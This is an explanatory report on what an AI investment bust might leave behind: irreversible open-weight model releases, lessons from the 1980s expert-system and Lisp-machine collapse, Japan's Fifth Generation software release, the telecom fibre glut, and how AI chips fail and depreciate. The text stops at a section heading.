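# Irreversible AI Releases and What Remains After an Investment Boom

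## What a boom leaves behind and what makes a release irreversible

An investment boom is a period in which money flows into a technology faster than its revenue yet justifies. Artificial intelligence has been in one since shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The money pays for specialised chips, the data centres that house them, and the people who use them to train AI models. Many earlier booms ended in a funding collapse, a sharp fall in the money available across a whole sector. Investors in British railways lost fortunes in the late 1840s, but trains ran on much of the track for the next hundred years. Whether an AI boom would leave anything comparable depends on what the money has made, some of which is unlike anything a railway company owned.

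The oddest item is the trained model, which is a long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model behaves. Some developers host the model, keeping the weights on their own servers and selling access, so they can change the model or switch it off at any time. Others release a model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify it. Such a release is irreversible because the developer cannot delete the copies on other people's machines.

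### Five outputs and who can take them back

An AI boom produces hardware, weights, methods, datasets and trained people. Some of these are what economists call rival goods, meaning that one person's use excludes another's. A chip is rival because the time it spends on one customer's request is lost to every other customer, whereas ten thousand people can each use a full copy of a file. It also matters whether the owner can take something back once others have it.

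| Output | Does one person's use exclude another's? | Can the owner take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Yes | Yes. An owner can cut off a tenant, and a lender can seize a server |
| Weights on the developer's own servers | No, though each request uses up chip time | Yes, by switching the model off |
| Published weights | No | No |
| Published methods | No | No |
| Published datasets | No | Not the copies, though a dataset that consists of links shrinks as pages vanish |
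| Trained people | Yes. An hour of work goes to one employer | No. Staff who leave keep what they learned |

Weights have two rows because publishing them moves them from one row to the other, even though the file itself doesn't change. They are recoverable only while they are secret. Methods are even harder to recall, because an engineer who has understood a paper can use its method without it. A patent can restrict what that engineer sells but can't remove the knowledge. Like a chip, a person can do only one job at a time, but nobody owns people. They can also teach their skills to others, which takes months, and they can retire or move to another field.

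Recalling released model weights is close to hopeless. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a cheap portable drive. Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded it, the developer asks them all to delete it, and each independently complies with a probability of 99%. On average, ten copies would remain. The chance that none would remain is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, and a single surviving copy is enough to recreate all the others. Real compliance is surely far below 99%, and the recalls that developers and dataset makers have attempted since 2022 left copies in circulation.

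A developer who withholds a model's weights this year can still publish them next year, but can't take them back once they are published. The release is irreversible because copies remain, though people may eventually be unable or unwilling to use them.

### Four meanings of "it persists"

People might say that two things survived the crash: that 70-billion-weight model, now on somebody's drive, and a server with eight AI chips in a data centre whose owner has just gone bankrupt. They could mean at least four things by "survived".

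A copy of the model almost certainly still exists. Drives fail after some years, but anyone can copy the file to a new one, and each copy matches the original bit for bit. The server also still exists and now belongs to a creditor, but there is only one of it, and no backup can restore it when its parts fail. How many years the parts last is disputed.

A saved copy of a model is useful only if someone can still run it. That takes a machine with enough memory to hold the weights, software that works on that machine, electricity and a person who can set it all up. Economists call these complements, meaning goods that a product needs in order to be useful. Engineers can reduce the memory needed somewhat by storing each weight in half a byte instead of two bytes. With some loss of quality, this shrinks the 140 gigabytes to 35, which a well-equipped desktop computer can hold. The server also has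 complements, namely a building, cooling, spare parts and power. If it draws ten kilowatts around the clock, it uses 87,600 kilowatt-hours a year. At ten cents each, that comes to $8,760, a modest sum compared with the several hundred thousand dollars that such a server costs new.

Obsolescence is a loss of value with no change in the asset itself. A model still answers as well as it did on the day of its release, but its users may leave for something better or cheaper. Models have become obsolete quickly during the boom years. Servers become obsolete too, since newer chips do the same work with less electricity. A funding collapse would slow obsolescence for both, because the boom pays for their replacements. A model that looks dated after a year of boom might stay close to the best available for several years after a bust.

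Anyone with a released model's weights and some computing power can train the model further on new examples, shrink it, or remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests. With a hosted model, people can make only the changes the developer permits. The weights don't include the data or the recipe that produced them, though, so they alone aren't enough to train a better model from scratch. Servers left from a boom can help train any number of new models, but making more servers requires chip factories, which depend on continued investment.

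The answers also depend on the user's resources. A university with engineers and a few servers can run the full model and adapt it, while a hobbyist with a laptop can run something smaller. Someone with neither servers nor a laptop has a file they can't run. Models and servers are complements for all of these users, so a crash that made servers cheap would make every downloaded model more useful. Much of the optimism about the aftermath of an AI crash depends on this relationship.

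### What people expect from a crash

Its best-known advocate is the novelist and technology activist Cory Doctorow. His December 2023 essay *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* divided technology bubbles into those that leave something behind and those that leave nothing. He put the dot-com bubble, which burst in 2000, in the first group. He recalled a founder selling servers for $250 each on a San Francisco pavement in 2001, but thought the people mattered more, because a generation had dropped out of university for dot-com jobs and learned programming at investors' expense. Cryptocurrency, in his view, left little except a few programmers who had learned a secure language. For AI, he expected small open models to survive, along with many people who know how to handle data at scale and use the standard software for training models. He expected the large models to disappear because, even if a buyer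 got a bankrupt company's model and servers for almost nothing, the electricity for each query would still make them very expensive to run.

By October 2025, predictions of what the boom would leave behind included cheap chips. In the Pluralistic blog post *The AI that we'll have after AI*, Doctorow predicted bankruptcy sales of chips, skilled people looking for work, and open models with much room for improvement, because their makers had had little reason to make them efficient. One example was a dishwasher voice assistant that runs offline on a processor costing a few dollars. Doctorow would not have been surprised if none of the giant models stayed online.

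The expected benefit of cheap chips conflicts with the same post's claim that AI chips burn out in two to three years, and faster under heavy use. If so, the cheap chips would not last long, and the open models would soon be back on ordinary computers. The argument about electricity also looks too strong. The largest models need several servers and staff to maintain them, but for hardware of this kind the purchase price outweighs the power bill, and a bankruptcy sale cuts the purchase price. Developers have meanwhile published models far larger than the "little" ones of 2023, so a large model no longer has to disappear with its developer.

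Doctorow made a better point about future models in his 2023 column. He argued that small models were spun off from big ones, so if nobody trains big ones any more, people will stop developing better small ones. That could happen even if every existing model file survives and still runs.

In 2024, some people concerned with AI safety expected a milder outcome. They thought a crash was quite likely because share prices depended on enormous future revenue. A sell-off could start if revenue merely failed to double in a year, even while the models kept improving. But they expected limited damage to the technology. Start-ups without revenue would fail to raise money, and very advanced AI might arrive a couple of years later. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost half its market value in 2022, and ChatGPT still came out that year. However, the leading laboratories kept their funding in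 2022, so this is a precedent only for a fall in share prices.

A commenter under the essay *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argued that a slowdown would mainly hurt the cloud companies that own data centres. AI companies can cut their spending on training and research at short notice, while a data centre built to serve users needs years of use to pay for itself. The slowdown would also create a glut of computing capacity and make computing cheap, which might leave AI developers about as well off as before. The commenter saw more danger in the technology giants losing interest, because their money pays for much of the developers' research.

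Remmelt (2025) wants to restrict AI development and saw a crash as the best opportunity to do it. Remmelt expected that executives short of money would struggle to resist a coordinated campaign, journalists would turn on companies they had admired, and the public would be angry about the waste. In comments under *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, Remmelt had put the chance of a large fall in AI investment and share prices within five years, lasting at least three months, at 80% or more in October 2024. By February 2025 Remmelt had lowered the estimate to 40%, and admitted having underestimated how fast technology leaders were gaining influence.

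The two camps disagree about the politics. Those who expect a mild crash also expect it to make regulation harder for some years, because people who had warned about powerful AI would look like alarmists who fell for the hype. Remmelt agrees when it comes to rules aimed at future superhuman systems, but is counting on other measures, such as product liability and limits on data scraping and computing power, that artists, workers and environmentalists already have reasons to fight for. Whoever is right, these rules act on data centres, companies, hosted models and future releases, and come too late for weights that people have already downloaded.

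### The boom at the end of 2026

Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the full year. Free cash flow, the cash from operations left after such spending, was negative in the quarter at three of the four. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports outflows of $33.5 billion at Amazon, $9.1 billion at Alphabet and $2.1 billion at Meta, and an inflow of $18.6 billion at Microsoft. Over twelve months, Amazon's free cash flow went from an inflow of $14.8 billion to an outflow of $42.4 billion, mainly because of its investment in AI (Amazon, 2026). Alphabet raised money in the quarter by selling $28.7 billion of debt and $12.4 billion of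 stock, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Cloud sales also rose, by 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google.

Investors have been nervous. On November 5, after midterm elections that raised the prospect of limits on data centres, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index were on course to lose more than $2 trillion in a day. The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reached a record, as Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Two weeks later Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion in an initial public offering that CBS News called a record in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price, valuing the company at about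 $1.75 trillion, based on figures in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). AI shares had recovered part of their losses by December 1. On December 4 they fell again after a report that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets, and Nvidia was down 8.1% an hour before the close, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

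No sector-wide funding collapse has happened as of December 2026. Share prices have dropped, but the big builders have barely changed their plans, and the largest share offering in history found buyers during the slump. Evidence about what a collapse would leave behind therefore has to come from the AI bust of the late 1980s, from single companies that have failed, and from measurements of how quickly chips and models lose their value.

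## The AI boom of the 1980s: machines, software and researchers after the money left

AI has already been through one complete commercial boom and bust, which began around 1980, peaked in the middle of the decade and was over by the early 1990s. Its main product was the expert system, a program that applied rules taken from human specialists. In *Implications for AI Research*, Ted Senator (2026) cites estimates of about $1 billion of investment in 1985. Senator and others count an earlier "AI winter" in the 1970s. The historian Thomas Haigh disagrees in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), arguing that the number of researchers grew steadily through that decade and that the only real slump began in the late 1980s.

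### Expert systems and the computers built for them

To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down candidate rules and loaded them into a general program called an inference engine. A rule for assembling computers might require a second cabinet for any order with more disk drives than one cabinet can hold. The engineer then ran test cases, traced each mistake back through the rules that produced it, and asked the specialist for a correction. Because the rules and the engine were separate, companies could also sell the engine without rules, as a "shell" to which customers added their own.

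The best-known expert system was XCON, which almost every textbook and magazine article on the subject mentioned. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used it to turn customers' orders for VAX computers into buildable configurations. Its first release had 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. IBM, General Electric and General Motors also built expert systems for their own use, and American Express had one that helped its telephone staff spot card fraud.

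Researchers wrote most of the early systems in Lisp, a programming language suited to handling symbols and lists. Lisp programs needed a lot of memory and ran badly on the shared computers of the time. Dan Weinreb, in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, remembers fifteen researchers at the AI laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sharing a machine with a one-megahertz processor and two megabytes of memory. Engineers at the laboratory designed a Lisp machine, a single-user computer with a processor built to run Lisp, and had a prototype in 1974. In 1980 people from the project founded two rival companies, Symbolics, which Weinreb co-founded, and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI). Their customers had windows, a mouse and a graphical screen years before most office workers did.

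Neither company sold many machines. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) reports that LMI sold about a dozen in its first year, at $100,000 each, and had sold only 23 by the end of 1983. Symbolics built between 1,000 and 2,000 of its main model, the 3600. Texas Instruments entered the market with a deal to supply 400 machines to another MIT laboratory, at prices neither start-up could match. Sales of Lisp machines came to $200 million in 1986, but by early 1993 all four leading makers had left the business or gone bankrupt.

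| Maker | Share of the market in 1986 | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | 58% | Filed for bankruptcy in January 1993 |
| LMI | 13% | Filed for bankruptcy in April 1987 |
| Texas Instruments | 12% | Dropped its Lisp machines in early 1991 |
| Xerox | 9% | Spun off its AI unit in 1988 and closed the spin-off in 1989 |

Much of the money behind these purchases came from the American military. Many of Symbolics' customers were researchers who depended on grants from DARPA, the military's research agency. DARPA began the Strategic Computing programme in 1983, partly out of fear that Japan would take the lead in computing. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's standard history of the programme, describes a ten-year, billion-dollar effort to produce robotic vehicles for the army, battle-management software for the navy and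 an automated assistant for air force pilots.

### How cheaper workstations ended the market

DARPA had planned its programme for buying researchers' computers around the four makers in the table. By 1986, according to Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program*, nearly all the researchers instead wanted general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun, at a third or a quarter of the price. Phillips puts the price nearer half and considers the Symbolics machine much better for programmers. But new techniques let ordinary processors run Lisp well enough for most purposes, and Sun could keep buying faster chips from manufacturers with far more customers than Symbolics would ever have. A Sun also ran the growing stock of Unix software, so its owner could use it for other work.

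Weinreb admits that Symbolics was slow to see any of this, because employees thought that colleagues who doubted the special value of Lisp hardware "just didn't get it". In 1986 the company signed ten-year leases on offices it would never need. Its revenue rose through that year and then fell, and the price of its machines dropped from $140,000 to $40,000 within six years.

DARPA's computer purchases shrank during a budget crisis in 1987 and 1988, and a backlash against expert systems began around 1988. But researchers had already changed their minds about Lisp machines by 1986, so the machines would probably have lost their market even if funding had not fallen.

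A 3600 that worked in 1984 could run the same programs just as fast in 1990, but by then few people would pay for it. The end of the AI boom did not slow this obsolescence, because the replacements came from the much larger computer industry, which kept growing. A used Lisp machine was probably not much of a bargain next to a new Sun. Anyone hoping for cheap hardware after a crash is assuming that nobody will sell something better for the same price.

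Symbolics' software outlasted its processors. By 1999, an emulator (a program that imitates another machine's hardware) ran it on a standard DEC computer about as fast as Symbolics' own chips ever had.

### Lisp survived better than the rules

The Lisp of the 1970s was a family of dialects, and a program written in one often failed in another. Common Lisp was a single agreed version. Two of its five main designers, Weinreb and David Moon, were founders of Symbolics. The language became an official American standard in 1994, and because anyone can follow a published standard, it didn't depend on Symbolics staying in business. It may even have hurt the company, since programs written in a shared dialect could be moved to cheaper computers. *The Lisp Machine* (Withington, 1991), a draft paper from inside Symbolics, lists the move towards standards among the reasons opinion had turned against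 the machines. Common Lisp never became a mainstream language, but Weinreb later worked at ITA Software on an airline reservation system whose core was written in it.

Some Lisp techniques spread more widely than Lisp itself. One is garbage collection, which automatically recovers memory that a program no longer needs and so spares programmers a common source of errors. Weinreb gives Lisp some of the credit for the spread of garbage collection, and considers Lisp a huge influence on Java and, through Java, on Microsoft's C#. He helped design Common Lisp, so he is not a neutral judge, and John McCarthy had invented garbage collection for the original Lisp around 1959, long before the boom. But Patrick Dussud directly links Lisp to C#. He was the leading Lisp engineer at Texas Instruments and later directed the Microsoft software that runs C# programs.

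The rules in expert systems fared worse. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) followed up systems from the early years of the boom and found that most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned between 1987 and 1992, while about a third were thriving. Gill blames the losses on management problems: users who didn't accept the system, developers who left, a botched handover to maintenance staff, or a change in the organisation's priorities. Technical or economic failure did not seem to explain them.

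Even successful expert systems needed a lot of upkeep. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems and their rules. Rules about products need constant editing because the products change, and the people editing them have to understand both the rules and the business. Even a perfect copy of XCON's 1985 rules would have been a poor guide to the computers DEC sold in 1990. Companies that had bought expert systems to save on experts had to hire specialists to maintain them, which few could afford, particularly when AI specialists were scarce and expensive.

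Firms that sold empty shells had misjudged the main expense, which was collecting the knowledge. Customers wanted products that already contained it. Of the four best-known vendors, Carnegie Group and Inference found buyers in 1998 and 1999, Teknowledge closed between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019. *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, a survey by the United States Department of Commerce, found that AI vendors' revenue more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, but four publicly traded vendors together lost $106 million on sales of $473 million.

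Those figures also mean that customers kept buying after the bust. A trade newsletter, *Expert Systems Strategies*, reported around 1990 that companies using expert systems had grown steadily more confident over three years, even though most of their computing departments remained sceptical. The Japanese firm Sekisui estimated that it was saving about $8 million a year, according to Stanford University News Service. Database makers such as Oracle built rule processing into their products, and in the 1990s programmers called much the same thing "business logic". The technique became an ordinary part of software, but most of the original rule bases decayed because nobody was paying to keep them correct.

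### The Fifth Generation project and its free software

The closest thing to a large open release in the 1980s came from Japan. Its Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982 to build computers that would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. They worked in Tokyo at the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), and Japanese computer companies supplied many more people under contract.

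ICOT designed its own programming language, KL1, and operating system. Both ran on special computers called parallel inference machines, which came in five models. Some programs sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors, which is hard to achieve with the irregular searches that logical reasoning involves. One program, the theorem prover MGTP, settled several open problems in an area of algebra. But Japan's computer industry didn't want the technology. In June 1992 the New York Times reported, in a story reproduced by San José State University, that the project was ending without having met many of its goals and that the government would give the software to anyone who asked, including foreigners.

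ICOT put 77 programs on a public server in August 1992. Anyone could use, modify, copy and distribute the software, which came without a warranty, according to the announcement that Chikayama (1992) passed on to other programmers. Once copies had gone abroad, Japan could not have recalled them, just as a developer today cannot recall published weights.

The programs were hard for outsiders to run because the main ones were written in KL1 and needed one of ICOT's own machines, which outsiders didn't have. ICOT had also released a version of KL1 for ordinary Unix computers, but it was too slow and limited for the large programs. In a newsletter five months after the release, ICOT (1993) acknowledged that people would find the software difficult to run. The government paid for a two-year follow-on project, largely to solve this problem. Its main result, KLIC, translated KL1 programs into C,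 a language that nearly every computer could handle. The first version came out in November 1993, and a version for parallel computers followed in September 1994. Supplying this missing complement to the free software took over a year and a second round of public money.

By late January 1993, more than 500 people had obtained the software, taking over 2,000 files. Uchida (1994) reports in *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project* that by the end of 1994, 12,000 files had gone to 2,200 sites in 45 countries, 40% of them to Japan and 30% to the United States. The average was roughly 350 files a month in the first half-year and 450 a month over the following two years. Interest grew a little once the software ran on ordinary computers, but it never rose sharply.

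A download doesn't prove that anyone ran the program, either. The best evidence of use comes from universities. Uchida, who worked at ICOT and had reason to be upbeat, reported that dozens taught parallel programming with KLIC. After ICOT closed in March 1995, its successor, AITEC, paid for more work on KLIC. AITEC lists an improved version from the University of Tokyo in fiscal 1995 and, in its 1997 catalogue, another from Toyohashi University of Technology. Businesses were less interested. A committee that assessed the project for the ministry had judged the results too far from the market for computer companies to turn them into products within a few years.

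As the main project ended, Bibel (1992) wrote in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* that its economic impact so far was "probably close to zero", but expected that it might become enormous in the long run. That hasn't happened. Parallel computing did take over the industry, but with other languages and other chips. The project's software has had little effect, though it has remained available to anyone in AITEC's online archive, along with technical reports and a museum of photographs.

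ICOT could not put everything it had learned on a server. Uchida observed that its methods for parallel programming were partly in papers and partly in the programs, but mostly in the researchers' heads. ICOT therefore set up fifteen small projects with Japanese universities to pass these methods on. The universities also took over the parallel inference machines, which Uchida hoped they would use to train researchers for decades, although companies were already starting to sell parallel computers.

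### Where the researchers went

The project's annual budget fell from ¥7.2 billion in the 1991 fiscal year to ¥1.3 billion in 1993. Over the same period, ICOT's own staff fell from 90 to 40, and the number of people working for it at other companies fell from 500 to 50. Most had come on loan from computer companies and went back to them, so few can have been left without a job. About 30 researchers moved to major universities. Uchida called this a "soft landing", which seems fair.

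In the United States the fall was harder, at least outside universities. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had imagined such a fall at a conference in 1984, when the meetings were beginning to feel like trade shows. In his worst case, the start-ups would fail, the money would run out and everybody would hurriedly rename their research projects. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, dropped sharply and didn't reach its low point until around 1999. It didn't fully recover until the early 2010s.

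Attendance probably exaggerates the loss of researchers, since many of those who came in the 1980s were salespeople and corporate visitors. Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the field in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and people looking for their first research posts. The Commerce Department's figures suggest that funding was tight but did not collapse. American spending on AI research stayed just above $200 million a year from 1990, with about three quarters of it coming from the federal government, while the share going to basic research declined. These figures start after DARPA's cuts, so they don't show how much funding had already been lost.

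People from the failed companies mostly took their skills to other kinds of software. Weinreb built a database for Lisp at Symbolics, then left with several colleagues in 1988 and founded a company that made a similar product for C++, a more popular language. A group at LMI that had written an expert system for controlling factories left in 1986 to found Gensym, which went public in 1996 and had more than 250 employees by 1999, twelve years after LMI's bankruptcy. These successes are a poor guide to the average career, because people who left computing rarely wrote about it.

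Neural networks were the most important technology to outlast the boom, though they had hardly been part of it. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting numbers called weights, and today's AI models are based on this idea. The leading American laboratories had given up on neural networks by the 1970s, and the main AI textbooks of the 1980s left them out or dismissed them in a couple of sentences. People in psychology and engineering departments kept working on them, often under names such as "pattern recognition". In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on back-propagation, a method for calculating how each weight in a network with several layers should change.

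Neural network research in this period owed something to a few stubborn academics on small grants, who often feature in histories, and to a large company, Bell Labs. Hinton moved to Toronto, partly because of objections to American computer scientists' work on missile defence, and from 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a modest network of researchers under Hinton's leadership. Bell Labs used training examples from the US Postal Service to develop neural networks that could read handwritten digits, and by 1996 commercial cheque-reading machines used the technology. American vendors of neural networks took in about $26 million in 1993, compared with $150 million for sellers of expert systems.

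The 1986 paper cost nothing to keep and anyone could use its method, yet neural networks stayed on the margins of AI until the 2010s because they needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1986. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image recognition contest with a network that ran on graphics processors, and investors came back. The expert systems boom had produced neither those chips nor the large image collection used to train the network. A published method can remain available for decades until the data and computing power it needs exist, but the money for them may come from a different industry.

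### How far the comparison holds

ICOT could copy its software to 45 countries, but in 1992 mostly universities and research laboratories with an internet connection could download it. Today hundreds of millions of people could download a model at home. The 1980s boom also left much less to download. DEC's rules were for its own use, and Symbolics and LMI each kept their improvements to MIT's original software private, so ICOT's release is almost the only large one to learn from.

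No one in the 1980s had a general-purpose trained model. XCON could only configure VAX computers, and ICOT gave away mainly tools that skilled programmers could use to build other software. A language model can translate, write code and answer questions as soon as it runs, and its owner can adapt it with new examples instead of interviewing specialists and writing rules. The weak demand for ICOT's software is therefore poor evidence that people would ignore released weights after a crash. ICOT's difficulty with special hardware is more relevant, because the largest open models also need machines that few people own, although those machines are standard products.

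The current boom is also much larger. Senator compares the roughly $1 billion invested in 1985 with more than $252 billion of corporate investment in AI in 2024, and notes that some of the richest companies in the world now supply the specialised hardware. AI was a minor market for the computer industry in the 1980s and is now one of the chip industry's biggest, so better machines might not keep arriving after a crash as they did then.

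## AI chips compared with the fibre of the telecom boom

AI chips have more in common with the equipment at the ends of telecom cables than with the optical fibre inside them, though people who are optimistic about what an AI crash would leave behind often compare chips to the fibre. Telecom companies buried that fibre in the late 1990s. Investors lost most of their money, but the cables stayed in the ground and bandwidth became cheap. Much of the fibre probably never carried any traffic.

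### What the telecom boom left in the ground

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the boom to 1997 and the bust to 2000. Companies were building for internet traffic that supposedly doubled every three months, or grew 16-fold in a year. The trade magazine Laser Focus World reports that an industry association traced this claim to a 1997 press release from the telecom company WorldCom. Traffic may have grown that fast for a while in 1995 and 1996, but after that it roughly doubled each year.

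Andrew Odlyzko, a former AT&T researcher, calculates in *What caused the telecom crash* that the total length of long-distance fibre grew fivefold from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001. Over the same period, new equipment could let each fibre carry about 100 times as much data. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold. Actual capacity grew less than that potential because most fibres never got the new equipment.

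The most widely repeated figures from those years are misleading. In 2001 Deseret News reported that 95% of fibre-optic lines were idle, and many people believed that networks used only 3% of their capacity. The 3% came from the investment bank Merrill Lynch, which had divided average traffic by the capacity of equipment already in service. Networks need room for peaks and for traffic rerouted from broken cables, so average use had been only about 15% even in the late 1980s, according to Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001). Hardy's *Is too much fiber not enough?* (2002) points out that the same Merrill Lynch study found 35% of fibre "lit", meaning that it had working lasers and amplifiers attached. A consultant's study of 22 major American routes, reported by Channel Futures (2001), found 22% lit.

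A great deal of fibre capacity was still unused around the end of 2002, although a fibre manufacturer had predicted a shortage for that winter. The research firm TeleGeography estimated that only 10% of fibres carried traffic and that those fibres used 10% of their channels, so the cables were using about 1% of the capacity they would have had with all their equipment installed.

The number of competing networks also overstates how much companies built. By 2001 the United States had 19 national networks, but many had built little of their own. Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, found that most of the route miles added between 1998 and 2000 were swaps or leases of space on other companies' routes. Hogendorn concluded that companies had swapped and leased too much but had not dug too many new routes.

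Bandwidth prices fell late and then very fast. *Growth in the “New Economy”* (Galbi, July 2000) reported that average American bandwidth prices had fallen little since the mid-1990s. Light Reading's *Solution for the Fiber Glut* reported that the price of leasing a long-distance line fell by an average of 70% over the two years to 2002. The price of one standard line between Los Angeles and New York fell from $1.8 million a year to $200,000.

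Many of the buyers came from Asia. Global Crossing had spent $15 billion on a worldwide network, according to Palazzo in *“Monster” Telecom Network Draining Oceans of Capital*. It went bankrupt in January 2002, and Singapore Technologies Telemedia acquired 61.5% of it for $250 million, according to Converge Digest's *Global Crossing Emerges From Chapter 11* (2003). Business Standard reported in *VSNL acquires Tyco for $130 million* that India's Tata group paid that sum for Tyco's 60,000-kilometre cable network, which had assets of almost $2.5 billion. A transatlantic cable that 360networks had built for $850 million sold for $18 million, according to Caslon. Among American buyers, Level 3 took over the network and customer contracts of its rival Genuity for $242 million, as InternetNews reported in *CenturyTel Bids $38M for Digital Teleport’s Network*.

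Some of these networks stayed in use long after the boom. When Level 3 agreed to buy Global Crossing for $3 billion in 2011, it was by most measures the third-largest part of the internet, according to Fortune (2011). But the spare fibre itself may have been less useful than people assume. Odlyzko (2023) told a mailing list for network engineers that his impression, from conversations rather than firm data, was that companies left much of the fibre from around 2000 unlit because better fibre came on the market. They did use some of the empty conduits, the pipes that protect the cable. A company would often bury four conduits and fill only one, so it could later pull newer fibre through the others without digging.

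Digging and rights of way were the expensive parts of laying a cable, and adding extra fibre to the same trench cost little. Lighting a fibre cost 10 to 20 times as much as the fibre itself, according to an analyst quoted by Light Reading. The lasers and switches that sent data through the fibre could be moved, and better ones soon became available. AI chips resemble this equipment, while a data centre's site, building and power supply are closest to the trench.

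### How a chip loses value

Most AI chips are graphics processors, or GPUs. Nvidia's V100 came out in 2017, the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022, so there are several years of evidence about how GPUs age. They can break, their rental prices can fall, and newer chips can do the same work with less electricity.

Few AI chips break. Doctorow makes the common claim that they burn out in two to three years, and Sayers (2026), in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, gives a range of one to three. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traces the one-to-three-year range to a single 2024 post that quoted an unnamed engineer at Alphabet. The popular figure of a 9% annual failure rate comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, but Meta was counting interruptions to training, and a restart fixes most memory errors, so the chip doesn't need replacing.

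Zeoli estimates replacement rates from the records of Delta, an American research supercomputer. Its operators replaced 0.36% of their A100s and 0.82% of their H100s a year. The H100 figure is based on two failures among 608 chips in 146 days, so the true rate could be as high as 3%. Even at 3% a year, five out of six chips would still work after six years, unless failures became much more common with age. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's experience suggests they don't. It ran 27,756 V100s hard for five and a half years, and only 0.4% ever had a memory error that the chip couldn't correct.

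Cloud companies have retired older Nvidia chips after seven to nine years, though the chips still worked. Nvidia stopped supporting the V100 generation of chips in new versions of its programming software after eight years. Existing programs still run, but the owner of an old chip gradually loses access to new programs.

Competition from more efficient chips is a better argument that AI chips have short lives. Nvidia now releases a new AI chip every year, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked in 2025 that once the new Blackwell chips were shipping in volume "you couldn't give Hoppers away" (the H100 is a Hopper chip). *Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) argues that a chip becomes worthless when its work no longer pays for its electricity. It compares AI chips to the specialised computers that mine bitcoin, whose economic life was estimated at 16 months.

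AI chips are much further from that point. By Zeoli's figures, running an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour, of which electricity is only $0.05 and the rest is mostly data-centre space. Customers pay between $1.02 and $1.58 an hour to rent one. But at a site that can't get more power, each old chip uses electricity that could run a newer, more profitable one, so owners may replace chips that still make money. They would have less reason to replace them after a funding collapse, because fewer new chips would need the power.

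Falling rents account for most of the value that chips have lost so far. An A100 cost $4.10 an hour at Amazon in 2020, and its rent has fallen by about 18% a year since. An H100 cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 and $3.60 in early 2025. By October 2025 customers could rent one for $1.70 an hour on a one-year contract. The price then rose to $2.35 by March 2026.

### Three years or six years on the books

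When a company buys a server, it spreads the cost over the years it plans to use the server. Under straight-line depreciation, it takes the purchase price, subtracts what it expects to get for the server at the end, and divides the rest equally over those years.

Zeoli gives the example of an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. The owner rents it out 70% of the time at market prices, which are assumed to stay at $2.35 an hour for the last three years. If the chip has no resale value at the end, annual depreciation is $13,333 over a three-year life and $6,667 over a six-year life. The table shows the profit the owner would report in each case.

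| Year | Cash earned after running costs | Profit with a three-year life | Profit with a six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $19,200 | $25,800 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $4,500 | $11,100 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $1,400 | $8,000 |
| 4 to 6, each | $12,000 | $12,000 | $5,300 |

The total profit over six years is about $61,000 either way. But the owner who depreciates the chip over six years reports $45,000 of that profit in the first three years, while the owner who depreciates it over three years reports $25,000. If the first owner scraps the chip after three years, they must record the remaining $20,000 of its cost as a loss all at once.

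A company that buys more chips every year has a young fleet, so depreciating them over a long life keeps its reported profits high while it keeps growing. Zeoli estimates that straight-line depreciation takes 31% of a fleet's cash earnings when the number of chips grows by 50% a year, and 40% when the number stops growing. The big builders' profit margins would therefore shrink after a funding collapse even if their chips kept working and rents didn't fall.

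### The dispute over useful lives

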